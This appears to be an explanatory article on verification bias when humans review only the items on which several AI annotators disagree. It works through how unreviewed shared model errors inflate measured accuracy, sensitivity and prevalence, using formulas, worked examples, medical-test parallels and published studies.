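# Verification bias when humans review only the items on which AI annotators disagree

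## How AI models label data and humans settle their disagreements

Verification bias is an error in the measured accuracy of a test that arises when the test's own results influence which cases anyone checks against the truth. Epidemiologists know it from studies of medical tests, and it can also affect datasets that AI models label. In a common arrangement, two or more models label every item, and a human reviews only the items on which the models differ. The other items keep the label the models agreed on. If all the models give an item the same wrong label, no human reviews it, and any accuracy figure that relies on the finished dataset counts that label as correct.

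### One dataset from start to finish

In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how well large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can check company accounts against the International Financial Reporting Standards, a set of accounting rules. They matched paragraphs from 329 annual financial statements with paragraphs of the rules to make 20,000 pairs. Each pair needed one of three labels: complied, not complied, or not applicable.

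Three models from three companies, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled all 20,000 pairs under the same instructions. A model that does this job is called an AI annotator, or in many papers a judge. All three gave the same label to 11,161 pairs (55.8%), and the labels for these agreements went into the dataset with no human check. Three junior accounting analysts, supported by two senior specialists, labelled the other 8,839 pairs, the disagreements, without seeing the models' answers. A human who decides the label when the models differ is called an adjudicator. The team dropped two pairs that the adjudicators could not label and merged the rest into a benchmark of 19,998 labelled pairs.

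A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the reference. When the three AI annotators agree, their shared label becomes the reference, so they match it automatically. GPT-4.1 matched the human label on only 18.3% of the disagreements, but it would score about 64% on the whole merged dataset because all 11,161 agreements would count as correct. Akasukpe and colleagues therefore score the three models on the disagreements alone, and they warn that a score on the unanimous items measures agreement with the models' label, not accuracy. People who later download the merged file may still score models on all of it.

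### Why people work this way

This method is appealing largely because it saves money. The three models' labels for 20,000 pairs cost about $60 at list prices, and without them the analysts would have had to read more than twice as many pairs.

The other reason is a belief that agreement signals correctness. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, borrow this belief from conventional literature reviews, where two people judge each paper independently and their agreement counts as grounds for confidence. On each of six datasets, they found that the labels on which three models all agreed were more accurate than the models' majority vote. These unanimous labels were 99% accurate on one dataset but 81% accurate on another, where the models agreed on 75 of 132 records and about one in five of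 the shared labels contradicted the human decision. Agreement did raise the chance of a correct label, but a team that looked only at agreement could not have known whether its labels were 99% or 81% accurate.

Akasukpe and colleagues trained a text-retrieval model on 4,930 of the agreed pairs, and it did about as well as one trained on 1,616 pairs with human labels. This seems a fair reason to use agreed labels for training. It is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the agreed set was three times as large and a model can learn even when some labels are wrong.

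### Test sets for answer verifiers

A verifier is a model or program that decides whether an answer is correct. Developers use verifiers to score other models and to assign rewards during training, so they need to know how often a verifier errs. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test set, VerifierBench, to measure this. They collected more than 1.32 million answers from 53 models. Three Qwen2.5 models first judged each answer, and the team discarded items as too easy if all three agreed. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the remaining items several times under different prompts. Items that received the same verdict each time became training data. After removing duplicates and unsuitable questions, the team had humans label about 5,000 of the items still in dispute and kept 2,817 for the test set. Humans therefore labeled roughly 0.4% of the collected answers.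 The team reports no error rate for the verdicts the models agreed on.

Unlike in the accounting dataset, no agreed label enters the test set, so an unchecked label cannot corrupt a score there. An answer that all three Qwen models misjudged in the same way is missing from the test set, and an answer that DeepSeek-V3 misjudged under every prompt is in the training data with the wrong label. Liu and colleagues also found that most of the disputed answers were incorrect, which they read as a sign that AI judges tend to accept wrong answers. If they are right, several judges could share this tendency, and a wrong answer that all of them accept would be mistaken for an easy case.

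*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes two test sets made by different methods. For the plain version, at least two humans labelled every item. For VerifyBench-Hard, five models first judged about 1.45 million answers. Humans then labelled 2,000 of these (about 0.14%), all drawn from the answers on which the models split three to two, and saw none on which four or five models agreed. The final set contains 1,000 of the 2,000 labelled answers.

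The selection rule almost fixes the average score of the five models used to select the items. When five judges split three to two on a yes-or-no question, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy must be between 40% and 60% however good they are. Their published scores on VerifyBench-Hard average 60.6%, slightly above that limit, presumably because the models were run again. The same five average 91% on plain VerifyBench, so their lower average on VerifyBench-Hard mostly reflects how its items were selected.

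### Screening the literature, and the basic measures

Researchers writing a systematic review, a survey of all the studies on one question, first have to screen thousands of titles and abstracts. Hilkenmeier and colleagues had 2,514 records in their review. Humans labelled 471 of them to test three AI models. The models then agreed on 1,647 of the remaining 2,043, and humans settled the other 396. This workflow required humans to read 867 records, a little over a third of the total, and make 1,458 separate judgments, compared with 5,028 under the conventional method. For the study, one reviewer also checked all the records on which the models agreed. Including the agreed records from the initial 471, humans and models differed on 46 of 2,049. The team advises against routinely checking the agreed records because this would undo much of the reduction in human work.

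Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, screened 1,888 records with two models, LLaMA 3.3 and LLaMA 4 Scout. Humans decided the records on which the models disagreed and those on which either model reported less than 80% confidence. The account of the screening does not give the number of such records. Separately, humans labelled a sample of 150 records regardless of the models' conclusions. The results of comparing LLaMA 3.3 with the human labels were as follows.

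| | Humans: relevant | Humans: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3: relevant | 54 | 7 | 61 |
| LLaMA 3.3: not relevant | 26 | 63 | 89 |
| Total | 80 | 70 | 150 |

If "relevant" is the positive label and the human decision is the truth, the table yields four measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the annotator marks positive: 54 of 80, or 67.5%. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
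- Specificity is the share of true negatives that the annotator marks negative: 63 of 70, or 90%.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly positive: 80 of 150, or 53%.
- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: 54 plus 63 out of 150, or 78%.

Accuracy moves with prevalence even when the annotator stays the same. The screening of all 1,888 records passed only 390, or 21%. If that were the true prevalence, LLaMA 3.3 would reach 85% accuracy with the same sensitivity and specificity, and an annotator that rejected every record would reach 79% while finding nothing. (The gap between 53% and 21% is far too wide for chance. Either the 150 records were not a plain random draw or the screening lost many relevant papers, and Wang and colleagues do not say which.)

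LLaMA 4 Scout missed fewer of the 80 relevant records than LLaMA 3.3 did (16 against 26). How well the pipeline works depends on how many records both models missed, because the models don't disagree on those and only a low confidence score could send them to human review. Separate tables for the two models don't show this number, which could be anything from 0 to 16.

A third review team, Cai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), published its plan in advance in *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders*. The team will screen trials with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two humans first label a random 10% of the records. Screening with the models continues only if each model matches the humans on at least 90% of that sample and the two models match each other on at least 95%. Humans then check every record that either model would include.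 Under the protocol as written, humans see a record that both models reject only if it was in the first 10%, although the team also commits to making no final decision based on the models alone.

Other projects add an audit sample, a random sample of the items on which the models agree, which humans label without seeing the models' labels. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, audits 20% of these items, while *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) audited 100 and overturned 10. An audit helps only if it counts the models' errors. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had two humans review 200 agreed items and concluded that agreement between models is a reliable signal because the humans agreed with each other over 95% of the time on where the errors were. That figure doesn't measure how often the models were wrong, since two humans can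 agree with each other while both contradict the models.

### Verification bias in medicine

The rule that two rejections settle an item has a close parallel in medicine. To evaluate a medical test, researchers compare its results with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out whether a patient has the disease. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains why many patients never receive the reference standard. When a scan for the spread of cancer shows bright spots, a surgeon can take tissue from one, but when the scan shows nothing, the surgeon doesn't know where to take tissue from. Angiography, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels, is the best way to detect a clot in the lung, but doctors consider it unethical to perform it on a patient whose other tests suggest a low risk.

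For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 80 ill patients and 90 healthy ones, and it clears 20 ill patients and 810 healthy ones. Doctors verify all 170 positives but only one in ten of the negatives, which adds 2 ill patients and 81 healthy ones. A researcher who analyses only the verified patients finds that the test flagged 80 of 82 ill patients, a sensitivity of 98%, and cleared 81 of 171 healthy ones, a specificity of 47%. The sensitivity is much too high and the specificity much too low, even though the doctors made no diagnostic errors. This distortion is called partial verification bias. It doesn't affect the proportion of positives who are ill, which is 80 of 170 in both the verified group and the full group. De Groot and colleagues point out that this holds only when the test result alone determines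 who gets verified.

Differential verification bias arises when every patient gets a reference standard but not all get the same one. In a study of the elbow extension test, a quick check for fractures, patients with a positive result had an X-ray, while those with a negative result got a telephone call seven to ten days later. The study pooled the two as if they were equivalent. Against the protocol, 181 patients with a negative result also had an X-ray. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate what X-rays for everyone would have shown, the estimated share of patients with a negative result who had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted before relying on the test.

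AI labelling can go wrong in both ways, depending on what the analyst computes. An analyst who scores the models only on the disagreements leaves out the unverified items, as in the cancer scan example. An analyst who scores them on the merged dataset uses two reference standards, a human's judgment for the disagreements and the models' own shared label for the agreements. Medical researchers call this second practice discrepant analysis and have argued over it. It is an extreme case of differential verification because the models' shared label can't contradict them, whereas a telephone call can at least contradict the elbow test. Both errors arise because the annotators' own outputs determine which items get a true label. From here on, partial verification bias means any error in an accuracy estimate that arises in this way.

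In the clinic, a positive result on one test usually leads to a confirmatory test. With two AI annotators, humans review an item only when the two labels differ. If the first annotator marks an item positive, for example, a human sees it only if the second marks it negative. Humans therefore see some of each annotator's positives and some of its negatives, in proportions that depend on the other annotator. The usual medical pattern, in which sensitivity is overestimated and specificity is underestimated, does not necessarily appear.

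Clinics also tend to verify at least a few of the patients whom the rule would leave out, as happened with the 181 elbows, and those few make a correction possible. When a pipeline sends humans only the disagreements, nobody checks the agreements. If two annotators give yes-or-no labels, exactly one of them is right about each item the adjudicator sees, so the items that both label wrongly are all among those that no human reviews.

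## How reviewing only disagreements changes the measured accuracy

Simple counting shows how far the unreviewed errors distort an accuracy figure. Suppose that two AI annotators, A and B, give every item one of two labels, and that the adjudicator is always right. Every item then falls into one of four groups. The letters stand for each group's share of the dataset:

- r: both annotators are right.
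- a: only A is right.
- b: only B is right.
- s: both are wrong.

A's true accuracy is r + a, and B's is r + b. When there are only two labels, annotators that are both wrong must have chosen the same one, so s consists entirely of shared errors. Humans review only the items in a and b.

### Scoring only the reviewed items

An analyst who uses only the human-reviewed items gets the verified-only estimate, which is a / (a + b) for A and b / (a + b) for B. Neither formula includes r or s, and the two estimates always add up to 100% because exactly one annotator is right on each disagreement. Their average is therefore 50%, whether the pair is actually 99% or 60% accurate.

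A's measured accuracy on the disagreements depends heavily on which annotator it is compared with. Suppose A is wrong on 1% of all items and B is also wrong on half of those. If B is wrong on 10% of items overall, only A is right on 9.5% of items and only B is right on 0.5%, so A scores 95% on the disagreements. If B is replaced with an annotator that is also wrong on 1% of items and shares half of A's errors, A's score drops to 50%, although its labels haven't changed. The scores still show which annotator is more accurate, since the one that is right on more of the disagreements is also right on more items overall.

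### Counting the agreements as correct

The resolved estimate counts every agreement as correct and uses the adjudicator's label for the rest. A's estimate is therefore r + s + a, which exceeds its true accuracy by s, and B's estimate is too high by the same amount. A's estimate also equals 1 − b, because A's mistakes are counted only where B was correct. Labelling more items in the same way does not reduce the error, since s is a share of the items and stays about the same as the dataset grows.

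The value of s can be small. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), which audits a computer-security benchmark using two rounds of model labelling, estimates that about 12 of the 1,400 agreed labels are wrong. Including the 107 disagreements brings the total to 1,507 items, so s is about 0.8%.

Even a modest s can change a conclusion. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used news summaries that humans had already labelled for claims the article does not support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the same summaries, with the old human label serving as a third annotator. In the smaller dataset, all three labels matched on 194 of 235 summaries, and two adjudicators settled the other 41. When accuracy was measured against the revised labels instead of the old ones, GPT-5 Mini's rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from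 87.7% to 96.2%.

Atasoy and colleagues suggest that existing benchmarks underestimate such models. Their higher figures are correct only if all 194 unreviewed labels are right. Each summary on which the old label and both models were all wrong puts both models' true accuracy another 0.43 points below those figures. Ten such summaries, about one in twenty of the 194, would return GPT-5 Mini to 86.0%, and twenty would return Gemini to 87.7%. On the 41 reviewed summaries, GPT-5 Mini was right 18 times and Gemini 32 times.

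### A worked example

Reviewing only disagreements can distort measured sensitivity far more than measured accuracy. For example, two AI judges, each with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, might label 10,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful and 9,800 benign. Their flags would be distributed as follows.

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
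| Harmful | 120 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Benign | 98 | 98 | 98 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 218 | 118 | 118 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

Humans review the 236 messages that only one judge flagged and label them all correctly. The finished dataset still has 138 wrong labels, because both judges missed the same 40 harmful messages and flagged the same 98 benign ones. The next table gives judge A's results, which are identical to judge B's. It includes precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, which medical researchers call positive predictive value.

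| Measure for A | True | Verified-only | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 140/200 = 70.0% | 20/40 = 50.0% | 238/258 = 92.2% |
| Specificity | 9,604/9,800 = 98.0% | 98/196 = 50.0% | 9,644/9,742 = 99.0% |
| Precision | 140/336 = 41.7% | 20/118 = 16.9% | 238/336 = 70.8% |
| Accuracy | 9,744/10,000 = 97.44% | 118/236 = 50.0% | 9,882/10,000 = 98.82% |
| Prevalence | 200/10,000 = 2.00% | 40/236 = 16.9% | 258/10,000 = 2.58% |

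The resolved figures are calculated from the labels in the finished dataset. Of the 258 messages labelled harmful, both judges flagged 218, and the adjudicator found the other 40 among the disagreements. A flagged 238 of the 258 and missed the 20 that only B flagged. A's resolved accuracy is too high by 1.38 percentage points, which is the 138 shared errors divided by 10,000.

Harmful messages are more than eight times as common among the disagreements as in the whole set, so the reviewed items also give a poor estimate of prevalence. Akasukpe and colleagues found a smaller difference in their accounting data, where the share of "complied" labels was 2.3 times as high among the disagreements as in the full set of model labels.

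### Why sensitivity moves by 22 points and accuracy by 1.4

The 40 harmful messages that both judges missed are only 0.4% of the 9,546 messages that neither flagged, but they are a fifth of all the harmful messages. The finished dataset lists them as benign, so they drop out of the denominator of A's sensitivity, which rises from 140 out of 200 to 140 out of 160, or 87.5%. The 98 benign messages that both judges flagged then count as harmful messages that A caught. Adding 98 to both the numerator and the denominator gives 238 out of 258, or 92.2%.

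Both changes raise sensitivity, whatever the numbers. Specificity can also only rise, for the same reasons with positives and negatives swapped, but in this example it rises by only one point because the shared errors are few compared with the more than 9,700 negatives. Precision rises by 29 points because almost half of the messages that both judges flagged are benign, and the resolved estimate counts all of them as true positives for A.

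Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, give the equivalent formulas for a new medical test compared with an older one, and apply them to a study of chlamydia in 324 people. The new test and the older method, cell culture, were both negative on 294 specimens, and Alonzo and Pepe calculate how the new test's accuracy would change if a third test found infections among those 294. Its sensitivity would be 88.9% if there were no such infections and 66.7% if there were nine (3% of the 294). Its specificity would fall only from 99% to 98% even if half of the 294 were infected. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes a similar asymmetry in trials that compare two screening tests, where missed cases can greatly distort sensitivity but typically have a negligible effect on specificity.

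### When a perfect review makes the estimate worse

A project could skip the human review and score A against B's labels. In the example, A flags 218 of the 336 messages that B flags, so its apparent sensitivity is 64.9%, about 5 points below its true sensitivity. A faultless review of 236 messages corrects many labels but makes this estimate much less accurate, raising it to 92.2%, about 22 points above the true value.

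Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) work through the algebra behind this in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*. When B's labels serve as the reference, errors that only B makes lower A's score, while errors that both make raise it. The two effects partly cancel. Human review of the disagreements removes the first effect but leaves the second, so A's score is always higher after review than before. Hawkins and colleagues point out that either score may be closer to the truth.

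The effect of human review depends heavily on how many errors the judges share. Suppose A and B keep the same sensitivity and specificity but are conditionally independent, meaning that for a given true label, an error by one judge doesn't change the probability of an error by the other. They would then share about 22 errors instead of 138. Scored against B, A would appear to have a sensitivity of only 30%, and human review would raise the estimate to 77%, much closer to the true 70%. Review would be well worth doing, but humans would have to read 468 messages, about twice as many as before.

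The more errors two equally good judges share, the less they disagree, so humans review fewer items and the judges' measured accuracy is higher. If two judges always give the same label, humans review nothing and both judges score 100%. Real models share errors far more often than they would if their errors were conditionally independent, so a low disagreement rate is poor evidence of quality.

### The effect of prevalence

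The next table changes only how common harmful messages are. The judges' behaviour on harmful messages and on benign ones is the same as in the example, so A's true sensitivity is 70% in every row.

| True prevalence | True accuracy | Resolved accuracy | Resolved sensitivity | Resolved prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.0% | 94.5% | 87.7% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 98.1% | 88.8% | 8.9% |
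| 2% | 97.4% | 98.8% | 92.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.2% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 1.2% |

As harmful messages become rarer, the error in accuracy shrinks from 10.5 points to about 1, while the error in sensitivity grows from about 18 points to 28. In the bottom row, only 20 of the 10,000 messages are harmful, but the finished dataset labels about 116 as harmful. A's sensitivity looks almost perfect because 100 of those are benign messages that both judges flagged.

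Lipman and Astles (1998) reach the same conclusion for laboratory tests in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*. They find that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is, and that a low proportion of abnormal specimens particularly affects the estimates of sensitivity and positive predictive value.

The resolved figure can overstate or understate prevalence, because it includes benign messages that both judges flagged and omits harmful ones that both missed. With these two judges, the errors cancel at a true prevalence of about 4.8%. The dataset overstates prevalence below that point, by a factor of nearly six in the bottom row, and understates it above. Most of the messages counted as a rare kind of harm could therefore be false alarms.

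### More than two judges

When three or more judges label each item and humans review every item on which the judges are not unanimous, as in the accounting dataset, each judge's resolved accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by the share of items on which all the judges give the same wrong label. Adding a judge can only reduce this share or leave it unchanged, because the new judge cannot make the existing judges agree on a wrong label where they previously did not.

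Suppose a third judge, C, joins A and B. It has the same sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are independent of theirs. C flags about 28 of the 40 harmful messages that A and B both missed and clears about 96 of the 98 benign ones that they both flagged. The shared errors fall from 138 to 14, and A's resolved sensitivity falls from 92.2% to 74.7%. Humans must review about 586 messages instead of 236. If C instead always gave the same label as A, it would add no disagreements and remove no shared errors, so A's figures would not change.

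Real panels fall between these two cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and their shared label was wrong on 29 of them, about one in eleven.

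Kohli did not send the remaining pairs to an adjudicator, but the data show what would happen under a unanimity rule. Humans would review 681 pairs, and the 29 shared errors would add 2.9 points to every judge's accuracy. The nine judges' true accuracy averages 67.5%, so their resolved accuracy would average 70.4%. On the 681 reviewed pairs alone they would average about 57%. This is a small bias for a panel with such a high error rate, but it comes at the price of reviewing two thirds of the data. (Kohli drew equal numbers of pairs on which humans disagree a little, a moderate amount and a lot, so an ordinary dataset would probably need less review.)

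With more than two judges, verified-only accuracies no longer have to add up to 100%. By the same counting as for VerifyBench-Hard, three judges choosing between two labels average between one third and two thirds on the reviewed items, and nine judges average between 11% and 89%. The average then gives some information about the judges, but it leaves out every item on which they all agreed. Likewise, GPT-4.1's 18.3% accuracy on the disputed accounting pairs doesn't show how often it was right on all 20,000 pairs.

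### More than two labels

With three or more labels, two annotators can disagree and both be wrong. These items form a fifth group, with share d. The adjudicator reviews and corrects them, so the resolved estimate still exceeds the true accuracy by s, where s is now the share of items on which both annotators chose the same wrong label. The verified-only accuracies become a / (a + b + d) and b / (a + b + d), which add up to less than 100% whenever d is above zero.

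In *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 800 claims from reviews of scientific papers, using the discussion between authors and reviewers to choose one of four labels for how well founded each claim was. They disagreed on 320. The human adjudicator sided with GPT-5-mini on 158 of these, with Claude on 136 and with neither on 26. The verified-only accuracies, calculated on these 320 claims, are 49.4% for GPT-5-mini and 42.5% for Claude, which add up to 91.9%. When the same models judged the claims against the text of the papers instead, the accuracies were 49.3% and 40.2%.

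The missing 8% or so shows directly that both models are sometimes wrong. These visible errors, where the models choose different wrong labels, can be used to estimate the shared errors, where they choose the same wrong label. If q is the probability that two wrong annotators choose the same label, then s = d × q / (1 − q), where s is the rate of shared errors and d is the rate of visible ones. With two labels, q is always 100%, so the adjudicator never sees an item on which both annotators are wrong. With more labels, wrong annotators can disagree. On a four-label task, most joint errors would end in a disagreement if the annotators picked among the wrong labels at random.

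Models often make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 64% to 74% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure fell to 26% to 27%.

If the two models in *Peerify* behaved like the image models, the 26 visible joint errors would imply between 46 and 74 shared errors among the 480 claims on which they agreed. Each model's resolved accuracy on the 800 claims would then be 6 to 9 points too high. At the shuffled rate, there would be nine or ten shared errors and a bias of just over one point. These numbers are illustrations, since Degtiarev and colleagues studied different models on a different task. The reviewed disagreements alone are not enough to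 estimate q for the *Peerify* claims, because they include only the joint errors on which the two models chose different labels.

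## How often AI models make the same mistake

The number of shared errors depends on how often each annotator is wrong and on how far their errors fall on the same items. For two annotators with error rates e1 and e2, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the relation as a sum:

share of items on which both are wrong = e1 × e2 + covariance of their errors

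The product e1 × e2 is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. The covariance is the extra overlap, and it equals ρ × √(e1(1 − e1) × e2(1 − e2)), where ρ is the error correlation. This correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both annotators are wrong on exactly the same items.

If both error rates are 10%, the product is 1% and the square root is 9%, so both annotators are wrong on 1% + 9% × ρ of the items. With yes-or-no labels, all of these are shared errors, and the disagreement rate is e1 + e2 minus twice the shared error rate.

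| Error correlation | Shared errors | Disagreements | One annotator's errors that reach a human | Wrong labels among the agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 13.5% | 68% | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 10.8% | 54% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 18% | 8.5% |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the human work, from 18% of the items to 9%, and multiplies the errors that nobody reviews by five and a half. (The two judges in the earlier example of harmful messages have an error correlation of 0.53.)

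Two annotators cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If their error rates are 10% and 5%, they share errors on 0.5% of items when the errors are independent and on at most 5% however correlated the errors are. One accurate annotator is therefore enough to limit shared errors.

### What researchers have measured

With more than two labels, the number of shared errors also depends on q, the probability that two wrong annotators choose the same label. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured q on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random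 picking. On a leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 12.7%. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

Degtiarev and colleagues found rates of 64% to 74% for three image models, a little above the four-option average. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions and found rates of 50% to 71%, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each rate is based on only 12 to 15 questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 models all got wrong. On some, every model chose the same wrong option, but on others their choices were about as scattered as random ones.

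More accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, even after they subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Kim and colleagues found the same after accounting for company, architecture and size.

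Better models can leave fewer shared errors in a dataset even when their errors are more correlated. If two annotators' error rates each fall from 20% to 5% while their error correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.6, their shared errors on a yes-or-no task fall from 8.8% of the items to 3.1%. However, the fraction of each annotator's errors that the other shares rises from 44% to 62%, so human review of the disagreements catches a smaller fraction of the remaining errors.

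Gorbett and colleagues measured that fraction for 15 open models, which judged whether claims from five datasets were true. They took each model's verdicts from simple classifiers trained on its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.28, and disagreement with a second model exposed only 43% of the better model's errors on false claims. That is less than the table above suggests, probably because the error rates were higher and often unequal.

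### Panels of more than two

Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.39 among the 36 pairs of the nine judges described earlier, with individual pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. Under a formula from survey sampling, k judges with average correlation ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) independent votes, or about 2.2 for this panel. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

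The effective number of votes describes how much a panel gains from averaging or majority voting, but it is a poor guide to how many errors go unreviewed when humans see only the disagreements. Two independent judges with this panel's error rates would both be wrong on about 10.6% of the items, whereas all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1%, or 51 sentence pairs. On 22 of those pairs, the judges chose different wrong labels, so a human would have seen them. On the other 29, they all chose the same wrong label, and these are the shared errors counted earlier.

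Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the judges on a panel of three or more are wrong together. If three judges are each wrong on 10% of the items and each pair is wrong together on 2%, all three could be wrong together on anything from 0% to 2%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2% of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, more than twice the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

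The format of the task also made a large difference. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one was right on every question. Chen then removed the options from 79 such questions and had models answer in their own words, and all of them failed on 10. A large panel of guessers will usually include someone who picks the right option by luck, and this protection disappears when there are no options to pick from. (Models that all fail an open question may still give different wrong answers, which a human would see.)

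All these figures rely on the reference labels being correct, and an error in a label looks the same as an error that all the models share. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 of 1,500 questions on which every readable answer was the same and contradicted the answer key. They treat these only as candidates for human review, since either the shared answer or the key could be wrong.

Gun (2026) partly checked for this problem in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*. Twelve models from nine developers searched 500 company documents for binding debt covenants, which are conditions that lenders impose on borrowers. Another AI model supplied the reference labels. In a typical pair, both models contradicted the reference 5.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. All twelve contradicted it together on 11 documents. Gun read these and found that the reference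 was wrong on seven, the models were wrong on two, and two were unclear. Correcting the seven wrong labels changed the ratio only slightly, from 5.5 to 5.6.

Reference labels can also hide shared errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that if the people who build a reference set have the same biases as the judges, an estimate of the judges' shared error will be wrong, with no sign of the error.

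### Judges that accept too much

Two annotators can share many errors because both are biased in the same direction. The VerifierBench paper suggests that AI judges tend to accept wrong answers, and *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured such a tendency, which it calls agreeableness bias. In that study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Humans labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (their sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (their specificity).

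A judge can have high accuracy and still miss most invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback (its sensitivity) and rejected 25% of invalid feedback (its specificity) would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

Two such judges would each accept 75% of the invalid feedback, so however their errors fell, both would accept at least 50% of it. A human who reviews only the disagreements would therefore see at most half of the invalid feedback. If the judges' errors on invalid feedback were independent, both would accept 56% of it, and with a correlation of 0.5, both would accept 66%. Low correlation therefore helps little when both judges are lenient.

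Jain and colleagues tried to offset the leniency by changing how the 14 votes were counted. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Sending an item to a human after a single objection would catch more invalid feedback but require more human review.

Changing the threshold at which a model says yes may reduce shared errors more. When Gorbett and colleagues used the 15 models' own yes-or-no answers without adjustment, two models both accepted a false claim 30.2% of the time. The figure fell to 13.3% after they raised each model's threshold so that it accepted about as many claims as its internal classifier did. More than half of the shared errors had come from the models' common tendency to say yes far too often, which a team can correct if it has some labelled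 data to set the threshold.

### Where the overlap comes from, and what a varied panel can change

Running one model twice gives the least protection against shared errors. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model, compared with 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. On a yes-or-no task where each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, both answers would be wrong on 8.2% of items when they come from the same model and 4.8% when they come from different models. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a science question were the same, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

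Choosing models from different companies helps much less than using different models in the first place. On Chen's first set of questions, the average correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them. On the second set, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. Kohli's most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger fall in correlation, from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of internal classifier, that share didn't fall at all. Part of the overlap comes from the product of the two models' error rates, e1 × e2, which a mixed panel doesn't reduce unless its members are more accurate.

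Shared training data is a plausible reason why models from different companies make the same mistakes, since developers use much of the same public text, but the evidence is indirect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between chat models and models built only to return a decision. It lists shared training among the possible causes, along with overly literal reading, unstated scoring conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot distinguish between these causes.

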